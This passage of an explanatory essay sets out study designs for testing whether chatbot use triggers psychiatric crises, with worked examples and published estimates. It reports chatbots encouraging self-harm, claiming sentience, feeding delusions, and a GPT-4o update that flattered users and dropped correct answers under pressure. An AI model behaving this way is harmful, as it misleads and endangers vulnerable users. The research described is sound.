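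The nearest attempt, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), instead estimates use directly. It examines how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users raised the subject. The paper's search of one incident database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 12 described safety tests and another three were composite stories, including a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Counting the people such statements referred to raised the 2025 total to between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two in 2024.

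Mengesha and colleagues therefore set the incident counts aside as a minimum and built an estimate from OpenAI's figures. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all chatbots and estimated that there were roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 conversations. By these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while the rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

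Separating the two trends improves on counting news stories, which would show only that things were getting worse. But the fall in the rate comes almost entirely from one assumption. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad responses in OpenAI's own tests of successive models on difficult conversations, and assumed that it held for every company's chatbot in ordinary use. A bad response also does not necessarily injure anyone. To use the same approach for psychosis, researchers would need to know how many users became ill, and neither incident databases nor tests of a model's answers provide that number.

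## Comparing each patient with their own earlier weeks

People who use chatbots heavily differ from people who don't in age, sleep, loneliness and probably much else that nobody has measured. Comparing each patient with themselves a month earlier avoids most of these differences. The epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced this method, the case-crossover design, in 1991, and early studies used it to look for heart attack triggers such as exertion, anger and cocaine.

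### A worked example with 200 admissions

The researcher first records the date of each patient's crisis, defined here as the day they entered a psychiatric ward. The seven days before that date are the hazard window, when a trigger could have acted. The control window is an earlier period of the same length for the same patient, such as the week that ended four weeks before the admission. The researcher then checks whether the patient was using a chatbot intensively in each window. The researcher needs to define intensive use in advance, for example as more than two hours a day, because someone who already knows which week ended in hospital may be tempted to pick the cut-off that gives the clearest result.

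Suppose that 200 admissions produce the following table. The numbers are invented.

| | Intensive use in the control week | No intensive use in the control week |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive use in the week before admission | 70 | 60 |
| No intensive use in the week before admission | 20 | 50 |

The 70 patients who used a chatbot intensively in both weeks don't help, and neither do the 50 who did so in neither week, because their use was the same whether or not the week ended in hospital. The evidence comes from the 80 patients whose use differed. If intensive use had no effect on when people fell ill, about 40 of the 80 should have used the chatbot intensively only in the later week and 40 only in the earlier one. The matched odds ratio divides the number of patients exposed only in the hazard window, $b$, by the number exposed only in the control window, $c$:

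$$OR = \frac{b}{c} = \frac{60}{20} = 3.0$$

On a logarithmic scale its standard error is $\sqrt{1/b + 1/c}$, or 0.26, which gives a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.0.

Adding more control weeks for each patient narrows the interval around the estimate. In *Core Concepts*, a review of such methods, Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a Hong Kong study of heart attacks and the antibiotic clarithromycin that compared the 14 days before each heart attack with 100 other 14-day periods. But they warn that the further a control window lies from the crisis, the more likely it is to differ in other ways. For example, a student's quiet week in August is a poor comparison for an exam week in January.

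Detecting a small effect requires many patients. If the estimated ratio were 1.1, the interval would exclude 1 only with about 1,700 patients whose use differed between the two weeks. At the rate in this example, finding that many would take about 4,200 admissions.

### Why genes and old diagnoses drop out

Let $h$ be a patient's risk of admission in an ordinary week, and suppose that a week of intensive chatbot use multiplies it by $RR$. Take a patient who had one week of each kind and went into hospital at the end of one of them. The probability that it was the week of intensive use is

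$$\frac{RR \times h}{RR \times h + h} = \frac{RR}{RR + 1}$$

The patient's risk, $h$, has cancelled out. With a relative risk of 3, the probability is 75%, which matches the 60 patients in 80 above. It is 75% both for a woman whose mother and brother have schizophrenia and whose weekly risk is 1 in 1,000, and for a woman with no family history and a weekly risk of 1 in 100,000. Childhood abuse or a diagnosis from ten years ago also cancels if it raises the risk equally in both weeks, even if nobody recorded it.

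The design is therefore a good way to test the claim that chatbots only attract people who were going to fall ill. In the first section's two invented scenarios, the chatbot either attracted vulnerable people without harming them or doubled their risk. A case-crossover study of the vulnerable patients would give a ratio of about 1 in the first scenario, because someone whose temperament draws them to chatbots was equally drawn to them a month earlier. The ratio would be about 2 in the second scenario, as long as the patients' use varied from week to week.

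Researchers can also test whether the effect is larger in some patients than in others, as Columbia University's *Case-Crossover Study Design* points out. Suppose that 50 of the 80 informative patients had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and split 40 to 10, while the other 30 split 20 to 10. The ratios would be 4.0 and 2.0. Chance could easily explain the larger ratio in patients with a diagnosis, because the first ratio divided by the second has a 95% interval of 0.7 to 5.6.

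One study shows that the answer can also depend on whether one looks at relative or absolute risk. Sariaslan, Larsson and colleagues (2023), in *Physical injuries as triggers for self-harm*, used Finnish and Swedish registers to study nearly 250,000 people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and had suffered a fall, a transport accident, a brain injury or an assault. They compared each person's risk of self-harm in the week after an injury with their risk in one week of each earlier month, going back up to three years. After an injury, the odds of self-harm were 2.0 to 2.9 times as high in this group and 6.3 to 7.6 times as high among people with no psychiatric diagnosis.

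The relative increase in self-harm after an injury was larger in people without a diagnosis, but the added risk was smaller because they started from a much lower rate. After a transport accident, people with schizophrenia and related disorders had 26.8 episodes of self-harm per 10,000 person-weeks, compared with 9.7 in their earlier weeks, or about 17 extra. People without a diagnosis started from between 0.4 and 1.2, so a six- to eightfold increase added only about 2 to 8. If chatbots worked the same way, the relative risk could be highest in people with no psychiatric history, even though the harm per user was greater in people who had one.

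The Nordic study also has a weakness that matters for research on chatbots. Comparing people with themselves doesn't remove the effect of something that was present that week and absent in the others. For example, a weekend of heavy drinking could lead to both a fall and an overdose.

### When the illness comes first

A patient's state of mind can change in four weeks, even though their genes don't. The main threat to a case-crossover study of chatbots is reverse causation, in which the early illness drives the chatbot use, because the hazard window is by definition the period when the patient was closest to falling ill.

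People's behaviour can change before a hospital visit without causing the visit. In *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits*, Guntuku, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) obtained the Facebook posts and medical records of consenting patients at an American hospital system. For 419 emergency visits and 167 admissions, they measured how each patient's language changed between two 30-day periods before the visit, and compared this with the change before a random date in the same patient's life. Depressed language increased by about a quarter of a standard deviation before an emergency visit. Before an admission, the largest increase, half a standard deviation, was in posts about doctors and appointments. Anyone who assumed that such increases were causes would wrongly conclude that posting about a doctor's appointment makes admission more likely.

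Psychiatric records can mislead in a similar way. *Clinician-recalled quoted speech in electronic health records and risk of suicide attempt* (Jayasinghe, Bittar and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,503 patients in South London. These patients attended an average of 2.9 mental health appointments in the 30 days before they were admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt, compared with 2.5 in a 30-day period two months earlier. They presumably had more appointments because they were getting worse.

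To see how much this could matter for chatbots, return to the 80 patients whose use differed between the two weeks. Suppose that a researcher checks when each of them began to lose sleep. In 30 of the 60 who used a chatbot intensively only before the admission, the sleep loss began before the use rose. The same is true of 5 of the 20 who did so only in the control week. Without these patients, the ratio becomes

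$$\frac{60 - 30}{20 - 5} = \frac{30}{15} = 2.0$$

with an interval of 1.1 to 3.7. Half of the apparent increase in risk has gone. If sleep had failed first in 45 of the 60, the ratio would have been exactly 1.

Ms. A, the UCSF patient who was already short of sleep when she began asking ChatGPT about her brother, would be among those dropped. Her sleep loss began because of a work shift, not her illness, but it could still have contributed to both the illness and her chatbot use.

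Dropping such patients can also overcorrect. Many people sleep badly in the last two weeks before an admission, however they use their phones, so a patient whose chatbot use rose in the final week is more likely to have been sleeping badly already than one whose use rose a month earlier. The rule would remove a larger share of the 60 than of the 20 even if lost sleep had no influence on chatbot use, so the true ratio could be higher than 2.0. It could also be lower, because some patients become suspicious or withdrawn before their sleep changes.

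### Dating the first symptom

A better remedy is to put the hazard window before the first symptom instead of before the admission. This requires the date of the first symptom, which researchers might find in chat logs.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest published set of such logs, 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories that the researchers had developed by reading the logs. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with human raters (kappa 0.57) about as well as the raters agreed with one another (kappa 0.61).

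A researcher could use labels like these to look for a user's first delusional message, but a single false label could put it too early. If the model mislabelled one ordinary message in a hundred as delusional, even a healthy user's log would usually contain a false "first delusion" within the first hundred or so messages. A sustained rise in messages labelled delusional would be a safer marker, but it would still only show when the user first wrote to the chatbot about the belief, which may be older.

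Chat logs are an unreliable record of sleep. A message at four in the morning shows that the user was awake, but a gap in messages could mean that they were asleep or just not chatting. Someone who had been lying awake for a week before opening ChatGPT would appear to have slept well until the chats began, and the chatbot would look like the cause of their insomnia. Dating the start of sleep loss reliably requires a source that doesn't depend on chatbot use, such as the smartwatch worn by the Danish man who believed he could protect Europe from tariffs.

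### Moving the windows

When researchers have no reliable date for the first symptom, they can ignore chatbot use in, say, the two weeks before admission and take the week before that as the hazard window. If the ratio is still high, an illness that began in those two weeks can't be the reason.

But the ratio would fall to 1 whether early illness had produced the original result or the chatbot had triggered the crisis within days, because the gap leaves out the days just before the crisis. A two-week gap also doesn't exclude the prodrome, which can last for months. A gap long enough to exclude it would test whether chatbot use in spring leads to an admission in autumn, which these methods do badly.

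In a time-stratified design, researchers take control days from the same month and the same day of the week as the crisis, which removes differences between weekdays and between seasons. *Suicide Around the Anniversary of a Parent's Death in Sweden* (Grotta, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who died on Monday 8 March 2010. The control days are the other Mondays of that month: the 1st, 15th, 22nd and 29th.

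Grotta and colleagues studied 7,694 suicides by people who had lost a parent. Among women, the odds of suicide were 1.67 times as high from the anniversary of the death to two days after it (95% interval 1.07 to 2.62). Among men, they were 0.57 times as high from the day before the anniversary to the anniversary itself (0.36 to 0.92). These results are fragile, because the study examined 29 overlapping periods for each sex and only 16 of the suicides occurred on the anniversary itself. But reverse causation can't explain them, since being suicidal doesn't change the date a parent died.

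Grotta and colleagues could use control days after the suicide because an anniversary falls on its date whether or not the person is alive. Chatbot use after a crisis doesn't reflect ordinary use, since the patient may be dead, on a ward without a phone, or told to avoid chatbots. A chatbot study can still match control days by day of the week, but they must all come before the crisis.

### Rising use and ordinary browsing

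When all the control weeks come before the hazard week, any general growth in chatbot use exaggerates the link between use and crises. This is a concern because ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about a third between February and December 2026.

The case-time-control design corrects for growth by measuring it in people who had no crisis. Each patient gets a matched control, whom the researcher assigns the same two weeks. Suppose that of 200 controls, 45 used a chatbot intensively only in the later week and 30 only in the earlier one, while 60 did so in both. Their ratio is 1.5, and dividing the patients' ratio by it gives

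$$\frac{60/20}{45/30} = \frac{3.0}{1.5} = 2.0$$

with an interval of 1.0 to 4.0. Among the controls, intensive use rose only from 90 people to 105, or by a sixth. Such modest growth can still produce a ratio of 1.5 because the calculation leaves out everyone whose use stayed the same.

Bots and colleagues stress that the correction works only if chatbot use would have risen equally in patients and controls. A popular new app might raise use equally in both groups, but early illness can raise it only in the patients, because the controls aren't becoming ill. They also describe a variant that takes its controls from people who will have the same crisis later. These future patients are more likely to share the current patients' vulnerability, but the method works only if they don't yet have early symptoms.

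A negative-control exposure addresses reverse causation more directly. This is an activity that the illness should increase but that probably doesn't cause it, such as ordinary web browsing. If 50 patients browsed intensively only in the hazard week and 25 only in the control week, the ratio for browsing would be 2.0. That would suggest that much of the chatbot's ratio of 3.0 reflects restless, sleepless patients using their phones more in general.

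Dividing 3.0 by 2.0 gives 1.5, but this estimate assumes that illness increases chatting and browsing equally. Mania makes people talkative, so it may increase chatting far more than browsing, which would make 1.5 too high. Texts and emails to friends would be a fairer comparison for manic patients. The estimate could also be too low, because browsing until dawn deprives people of sleep and may itself do some harm, in which case the division would hide part of the chatbot's effect.

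### Following the same person for a year

The self-controlled case series uses a longer stretch of each patient's life than the case-crossover study, which starts from the crisis and looks back at exposure. It starts from the periods of exposure and compares how often crises happen inside and outside them. Paddy Farrington introduced the method in 1995 to study vaccine safety, and according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* it became widely known through work on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism.

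*A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series, case-crossover design* gives the model. The expected number of events for patient $i$ in period $k$ is

$$\lambda_{ik} = t_{ik} \times e^{\phi_i + \beta X_{ik}}$$

where $t_{ik}$ is the length of the period, $e^{\phi_i}$ is the patient's own rate of crises without the exposure, and $X_{ik}$ is 1 during intensive use and 0 otherwise. The rate ratio is $e^{\beta}$. For a patient with one crisis, $t_1$ weeks of intensive use and $t_0$ other weeks, the probability that the crisis fell during intensive use is

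$$\frac{t_1 e^{\beta}}{t_1 e^{\beta} + t_0}$$

and the personal rate has again cancelled out.

Suppose 100 patients each had one crisis in a year made up of 8 weeks of intensive chatbot use and 44 other weeks. If chatbots had no effect, about 15 of the crises would fall in the weeks of intensive use. If 35 fell in those weeks, the rate ratio would be (35/8) ÷ (65/44), or about 3.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.5.

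This calculation assumes that the crisis does not change later exposure. A crisis will often change later chatbot use, as when the ward's care plan for the man who had taken psilocybin included "no ChatGPT". The resulting error can be large. Suppose that 52 people would each use a harmless chatbot intensively for the same eight weeks in the middle of the year, and that one of them falls ill in each week of the year. The 22 who fall ill before those eight weeks follow their doctors' advice and never start using it, so the comparison excludes them. Of the other 30, 8 fall ill during the eight weeks of intensive use and 22 afterwards. They have one crisis a week during intensive use and one every two weeks over the remaining 44 weeks, so the calculation gives a rate ratio of 2.0 even though the chatbot had no effect.

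Vaccine researchers check for this problem by plotting events against the date of vaccination. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* found that hospital admissions dipped in the 28 days before vaccination, presumably because people who had just been seriously ill put off the injection. The study treated those 28 days as a separate period so that the dip would not lower the baseline. A chatbot study could plot events against the date each person's intensive use began. It could also follow each person only from that date, one of the solutions Bots and colleagues give for a single exposure.

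A study of a stimulant illustrates how early illness can also distort a case series. *Methylphenidate and the risk of psychotic disorders and hallucinations in children and adolescents in a large health system* (Man and colleagues, 2016) used Hong Kong records of 20,586 young people who had taken methylphenidate, one of Ms. A's two drugs. Of these, 103 had a first psychotic event. Compared with the rate at other times, the rate of such events was 1.02 times as high while patients were taking the drug (95% interval 0.53 to 1.97) and 4.64 times as high in the period just before treatment began (2.17 to 9.92).

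The stimulant can't have caused psychotic symptoms recorded before the first dose. Most likely, troubled children were seeing doctors, who noticed the symptoms and also started the stimulant. If the researchers had misdated the first dose by a few weeks, they might have blamed the drug for some of those symptoms. Prescriptions are dated, but intensive chatbot use begins gradually, so researchers have to decide what counts as its start.

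### Which crises suit these methods

Maclure and Mittleman (2000) reviewed the first decade of case-crossover studies and concluded that the design works best when exposure comes and goes, its effect is immediate and brief, and the outcome is abrupt. The last condition fits a suicide attempt but not a slowly developing psychosis.

| Crisis | How well can researchers date it? | Case-crossover design | Self-controlled case series |
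|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt that the person survives | Usually to the day | Suitable | Possible, if the analysis allows for changed use afterwards |
| Death by suicide | Usually to the day | Suitable, if the family can provide the log | Unsuitable in its standard form, because death ends the follow-up |
| Mania | Often to within days, from sleep and activity | Suitable, with the window before the first sleepless night | Possible for a first episode |
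| Admission with psychosis | To the day, but the illness began earlier | Suitable for what brought on the admission | Possible, with the same limit |
| Psychosis that develops over months | Poorly | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

Hospital admission is a useful outcome as long as researchers don't mistake it for the start of the illness. A man may have believed for a year that his neighbours were spying on him, and still be admitted because of something that happened that same week. If intensive chatbot use makes such admissions more frequent, it is making an existing illness worse.

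Bots and colleagues say that self-controlled designs have traditionally been used to answer "why now", while other designs are used to answer "why me". A ratio of 3.0 would be evidence that chatbots influence when crises happen, but it would not show which patients would otherwise have stayed well and which would have gone into hospital a fortnight later.

These methods can also miss harm that builds up slowly. The 13-year-old girl in West London had been exchanging messages with a chatbot for three months before she came to hospital, and Aquilina quotes her as later recalling that she "would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it". If she was already doing so a month before her admission, she would be like the 70 patients in the invented example who used a chatbot intensively in both weeks, and she wouldn't affect the ratio. The same would be true of the Danish man if his use was already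 heavy by then. A ratio of 1.0 would therefore be evidence against a short-term trigger, but it wouldn't rule out harm from months of conversation.

People who start using a chatbot and never stop cause the opposite error. They can appear in the table as exposed only in the later week, but never only in the earlier one. If there are many of them, the ratio rises even if the chatbot is harmless. Bots and colleagues call this persistent user bias and report that adding a control group reduces it but doesn't remove it.

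### Who has the logs

Nobody appears to have published a case-crossover study or a self-controlled case series of chatbot use and psychosis. Either would need dated records of both chatbot use and illness for the same people, and different organizations hold the two kinds of record.

In January 2026, UCSF announced a study with Stanford University that would compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. By the autumn, according to UCSF Magazine, the team was inviting patients of UCSF's psychiatric clinics to send in their logs. It had no results to report. Sarma, who leads the study, wants to know whether people write more, or choose different words, when they are depressed, manic or psychotic. He hopes to find signs of an approaching crisis that companies could use to restrict access to a chatbot or, for children, to alert parents.

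A marker of illness does not have to be a cause, so the study could find one without settling whether chatbots do harm. But the same data would allow a case-crossover analysis if the team records when symptoms began and collects logs that go back well before then. Recruiting through clinics is clearly better than the way the 19 logs were gathered, since many of those came from members of a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Moore and colleagues also left out logs without signs of delusions, which was reasonable for describing delusional conversations but would invalidate a study of cause.

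Even in a clinic, patients choose whether to take part. A family that watched a son type all night before his breakdown has more reason to send in his log than a family that noticed nothing. Such families would add patients to the 60 but not to the 20, which would inflate the ratio. Inviting every patient after an admission and recording who refuses would at least show how large the problem could be.

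In the South London study, Jayasinghe and colleagues began with 14,960 patients hospitalized after a suicide attempt, but had to exclude 90% of them because there were no clinical notes for one or both of the periods being compared. Missing records should be less of a problem with chat logs. A month without clinical notes may mean only that nobody saw the patient, but a month without messages in a complete log means that the patient didn't use that account. That gap would be misleading only if the patient had deleted conversations or switched to another chatbot.

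A British study of self-harm offers a model for collecting the data. *Observational prospective study of social media, smartphone use and self-harm* (Bye, Carter and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to follow as many as 600 psychiatric patients aged 13 to 25 for six months and examine the seven days before any episode of self-harm. Participants request their own data from platforms such as Instagram and TikTok and upload it to the study's website, while an app records when and for how long they use other apps. They consent separately to each kind of data and can refuse some without leaving the study. The researchers expected at least 150 participants to harm themselves during the study.

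Using that plan to study chatbots would provide several of the remedies at once. The app's record of other phone use could serve as the negative control and give some idea of when the person was awake. Because the recording starts before the crisis, researchers would not have to reconstruct the order of events afterwards. The difficulty is recruiting enough people. Self-harm is common among young psychiatric patients, but first episodes of psychosis are rare even among people at some risk. At the pooled rate of 26.6 per 100,000 a year, researchers would have to follow about 750,000 people for a year to observe 200 first episodes.

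Only the companies have records on that scale. OpenAI can screen its users' conversations, since it has estimated how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. Au Yeung and colleagues convert that estimate to about 560,000 people. In principle, the company could compare the first week in which each user shows such signs with the same user's earlier weeks.

Such an analysis would be seriously flawed because someone who sends 400 messages in a week has more chances to write something that the screening picks up than someone who sends 20. Intensive use and apparent illness would therefore go together even if chatbots were harmless. The outcome has to come from a source outside the conversation, such as hospital records. With a patient's consent, a hospital could send the company the patient's account name and receive hourly message counts for the previous year, without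 any of the text. That would be enough to fill in the table of 200 admissions, but someone would still have to ask the patient and the family when the first symptom appeared.

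## Comparing users with non-users and one chatbot version with another

Comparing patients with their own earlier weeks can show whether heavy chatbot use triggers a crisis within days. To learn whether it causes illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well, researchers have to compare heavy users with other people. The two groups differ in many ways besides chatbot use, and a survey of young Americans gives some idea of how much.

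### Who uses chatbots heavily

For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) recruited people aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After they removed incomplete and inattentive responses, 952 people remained, of whom 846 had used generative AI. Everyone answered 21 questions about unusual experiences and how distressing they were. Buck and Maheux treated a distress score of 20 or more as elevated risk of psychosis, and 28% of the sample scored that high. Far fewer than 28% of people ever become psychotic, and they note that only a clinician can establish whether someone is at high risk.

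The two groups were about equally likely to have tried generative AI (90% and 88%), but people at elevated risk used it more often.

| Among people who had used generative AI | Elevated risk (241) | Low risk (605) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.6 (1.7–3.8) |
| Start six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.1 (1.4–3.3) |
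| Usually spend more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.3 (0.8–2.1) |
| See AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.1 (2.2–4.2) |
| Say AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.3 (3.6–11.2) |
| Believe AI is an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% | 2.6 (1.8–3.7) |

The last two rows come from a set of 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of people at elevated risk agreed with each statement, compared with 2.8% to 14.7% of people at low risk. These percentages measure agreement with the statements, not rates of AI-associated psychosis. The 30.7% is for an opinion that many healthy people hold, and more than half of those who agreed with it (89 of 163) were in the low-risk group. Believing that AI has revealed a plot against you is closer to a delusion, but a suspicious person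 will tend to score highly on both the risk questionnaire and the AI statements, so part of the association comes from overlap between the two measures. Participants took the survey only once, so it can't show whether chatbots worsened anyone's symptoms.

It is more useful as a measure of confounding. Of the people who used a chatbot several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of those who used one less. Suppose that chatbots are harmless and that people at elevated risk are ten times as likely as others to have a first episode. Heavy users would still fall ill more often, with a relative risk of

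$$\frac{0.47 \times 10 + 0.53}{0.26 \times 10 + 0.74} \approx 1.6$$

If a study found a relative risk of 1.6 for heavy users compared with everyone else, the difference could therefore be due entirely to who uses chatbots heavily. The true confounding could be smaller, because chatbot use may have raised some heavy users' scores.

Surveys like this one rely on people to estimate their own use. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) avoids that by linking people's ChatGPT histories to their scores on a standard depression questionnaire. Mental health made up 5.7% of the conversations of the 195 people with higher scores and 3.1% of those of the 571 people with lower scores. In the two weeks before the questionnaire, the shares were 6.7% and 3.2%. One would expect people with more symptoms to discuss mental health more, whether or not the chatbot harms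 them.

### OpenAI's 0.07%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. This is the most widely quoted company figure, and with 800 million weekly users at the time, it amounted to about 560,000 people. OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of these signs, had outside clinicians review them, and used a detection system to look for matches in real conversations. It called the result an initial analysis that might change materially.

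The signs are so rare that small detection errors can greatly change the estimate. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it didn't publish how many. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. It would correctly flag 0.018% of all users and wrongly flag about 0.05%. The total would be close to 0.07%, and nearly three in four flagged users would show no such signs.

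OpenAI's 0.07% includes anyone who shows signs in a given week, such as a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years. Even if accurate, it is therefore not an incidence, which counts only people who fall ill during a period. At the pooled rate from the first section, about 4,100 of 800 million people would have a first episode in an average week. OpenAI's figure amounts to 560,000 people, 137 times as many. Multiplying that by 52 to get a yearly total could count the same person up to 52 times.

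Nobody has applied the same test to people who don't use ChatGPT, so the figure of 560,000 doesn't show an excess either. If roughly one adult in 250 has a psychotic illness, 800 million users would include 3.2 million people with one even if the chatbot were harmless. The much lower figure isn't reassuring, because many people with psychosis are well on medication or never mention their symptoms to a chatbot.

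In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* described new safeguards and ways of testing long conversations, but gave no new estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had already warned that changes in its methods could make future measurements hard to compare with past ones, so a later figure might not help much. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* reports that a study published by Anthropic of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude found severe "disempowerment" in fewer than one in a thousand. That is a rate per conversation, for a much broader problem than psychosis, so it can't be used to check OpenAI's figures.

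### Following users and questioning patients

In a cohort study, researchers recruit people who are well, record how much they use chatbots, and count how many at each level of use later fall ill. Because the researchers record chatbot use before anyone falls ill, they don't have to reconstruct it afterwards. No such study of chatbot use and first psychiatric episodes appears to exist yet, perhaps mainly because it would have to be very large.

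With equal numbers of heavy users and other people, the number of first episodes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk $RR$ is approximately

$$D = \frac{4 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln RR)^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance test and 0.84 to the 80% chance of success. For a relative risk of 1.5, this gives about 190 cases. At the pooled rate, other people would have 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 person-years and heavy users 39.9. The average is 33.25, so researchers would need about 570,000 person-years to see 190 cases.

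| True relative risk | First episodes needed | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 65 | 160,000 |
| 1.5 | 190 | 570,000 |
| 1.2 | 940 | 3.2 million |
| 1.1 | 3,450 | 12 million |

These figures assume that half of the participants are heavy users. In a study of a whole population where only 1% are heavy users, detecting a relative risk of 1.5 would take about 18 million person-years, because so few cases would occur in that group. A country's health records could cover that many person-years, but they don't record who uses a chatbot.

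The study could be smaller if it followed people who are already at high risk. If 5% of the patients at a clinic for early warning signs of psychosis became psychotic each year, about 3,000 person-years would be enough to detect the same relative risk. Several large clinics could provide that together. The result would apply only to people like their patients, but these are the people whom most psychiatrists worry about.

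In a case-control study, researchers recruit patients with a first episode and comparable people without one, then ask how many in each group had been using a chatbot heavily. If 13% of the comparison group were heavy users, as in Buck and Maheux's survey, the study would need roughly 700 people in each group to detect a relative risk of 1.5. That is far more practical than following hundreds of thousands of people.

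But such a study depends on accurate memories of past chatbot use. A patient's family that has read about "AI psychosis" will try to recall late nights with ChatGPT, while a healthy person's family has no reason to. Account histories from both groups would solve this if both were equally willing to share them. To limit reverse causation, the researchers should also measure use perhaps six to twelve months before the first symptom.

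### What matching leaves behind

People who are lonely, can't sleep or have begun to feel that something is wrong have more reason than most to talk to a chatbot. Age also confounds comparisons between users and non-users, because psychosis tends to begin at the ages when chatbot use is high.

Researchers can match each heavy user with someone of the same age, sex and psychiatric history who was equally lonely and slept equally badly before the heavy use began. Mental state is harder to match than age because it is harder to measure. Two people with "depression" in their records may have been through very different things, and the one who was worse off is probably the heavy user. If matching lowers the relative risk from 1.6 to 1.3, better measurements might lower it further, and it is hard to know when the matching is good enough.

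Comparing users with a more similar group than non-users, called an active comparator, reduces some of this confounding. The FDA did this when it compared GLP-1 drugs with another class of diabetes drug. A chatbot study could compare people who start using a chatbot heavily with people who start using an online game or discussion forum just as heavily. Both groups would include many people who are lonely and awake at night. If chatbot users still had more first episodes, loneliness and screen time would be less likely explanations.

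People's reasons for choosing a chatbot over another activity can still bias the comparison. Someone with a new theory of physics and no one to discuss it with will get more out of a chatbot than out of a football game, and such a theory can be an early symptom. Discussion forum users are a closer comparison group, though forums may feed delusions too.

### Why hospital totals might not move

If chatbots caused many new illnesses, one might expect psychiatric admissions and emergency visits to have climbed since the end of 2022. The studies of such trends published so far were hardly designed to test this. *Impact of COVID-19 on emergency department visits for individuals with psychotic disorders* (Giovannini-Green, Mugford and Gao, 2025) tracked young people in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, but its data end in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. *Emergency Psychiatry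 in adolescence and emerging adulthood* (Mauceri, Paz Eraso and colleagues, 2026) covers patients aged 25 or under at an Italian hospital from 2021 to 2024, so it has no baseline from before the pandemic. A baseline matters because emergency visits fell overall during the pandemic, and some of any later rise would only be a return to normal.

*Evolving sex-specific trends in mental health-related emergency department visits (2010–2023)* has a much longer baseline, from 643 French hospitals, but only one year of data after ChatGPT's release. The American figures it reviews show that mental health visits were growing long before chatbots. Mental health accounted for 4.9% of emergency visits in 1992 and 6.3% in 2001, and for about 12.3% of adult visits in 2017–2019. More growth after 2022 would therefore be unsurprising.

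The mix of patients also changes over time. *Evolving trends in psychiatric emergency services in Southern China* covers 2018 to 2024, when the share of visits classed as low urgency rose from 23% to 51%. Doctors also gave fewer patients an unspecified diagnosis. When doctors diagnose more specifically, recorded cases of psychosis can rise even if no more people fall ill.

A real effect could easily be lost among such changes. If a share $p$ of the population uses chatbots heavily, and heavy use multiplies the risk of a first episode by $RR$, total first episodes rise by a fraction $p \times (RR - 1)$. A country with 10 million adults would normally have about 2,660 first episodes a year. If 1% of them were heavy users and heavy use doubled the risk, there would be 27 more, but chance alone commonly moves the total by about 50. If 10% were heavy users and $RR$ were 1.5, there would be 133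 more, or 5%. That rise might show up in a careful register, but probably not in a count of all admissions for psychosis, because most are of people who have been ill before. If one admission in ten were a first episode, a 5% rise in first episodes would raise total admissions by only 0.5%.

Chatbots may also add some emergency visits by persuading frightened users to see a doctor, and prevent others by talking users through a bad night.

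An excess of psychosis cases would be easier to detect among older adults, because their baseline rate is much lower. An extra 2 cases per 100,000 would be a rise of 36% among people aged 60 to 64, but less than 5% among those aged 18 to 24. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) notes emerging evidence that many people in the reported cases are older than the usual age for a first psychosis. The evidence on age is mixed, though. The median was 35 in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed from the Human Line Project's form, but 27.5 in the Vanderbilt hospital records.

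### The rise and removal of GPT-4o

Comparing versions of the same chatbot avoids many of these problems. When a company replaces a model for everyone overnight, the timing doesn't depend on any user's state of mind. Researchers call this a natural experiment, and several such experiments have involved GPT-4o.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In April 2025 it updated the model's personality to make conversations feel more natural and engaging. Within days, users reported that it flattered them for ordinary remarks, agreed with plainly false statements and dropped correct answers under slight pressure. *M-CARE* (2026) attributes this to training that gave too much weight to users' immediate satisfaction. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and withdrew the update within days, but the earlier version of GPT-4o remained in use.

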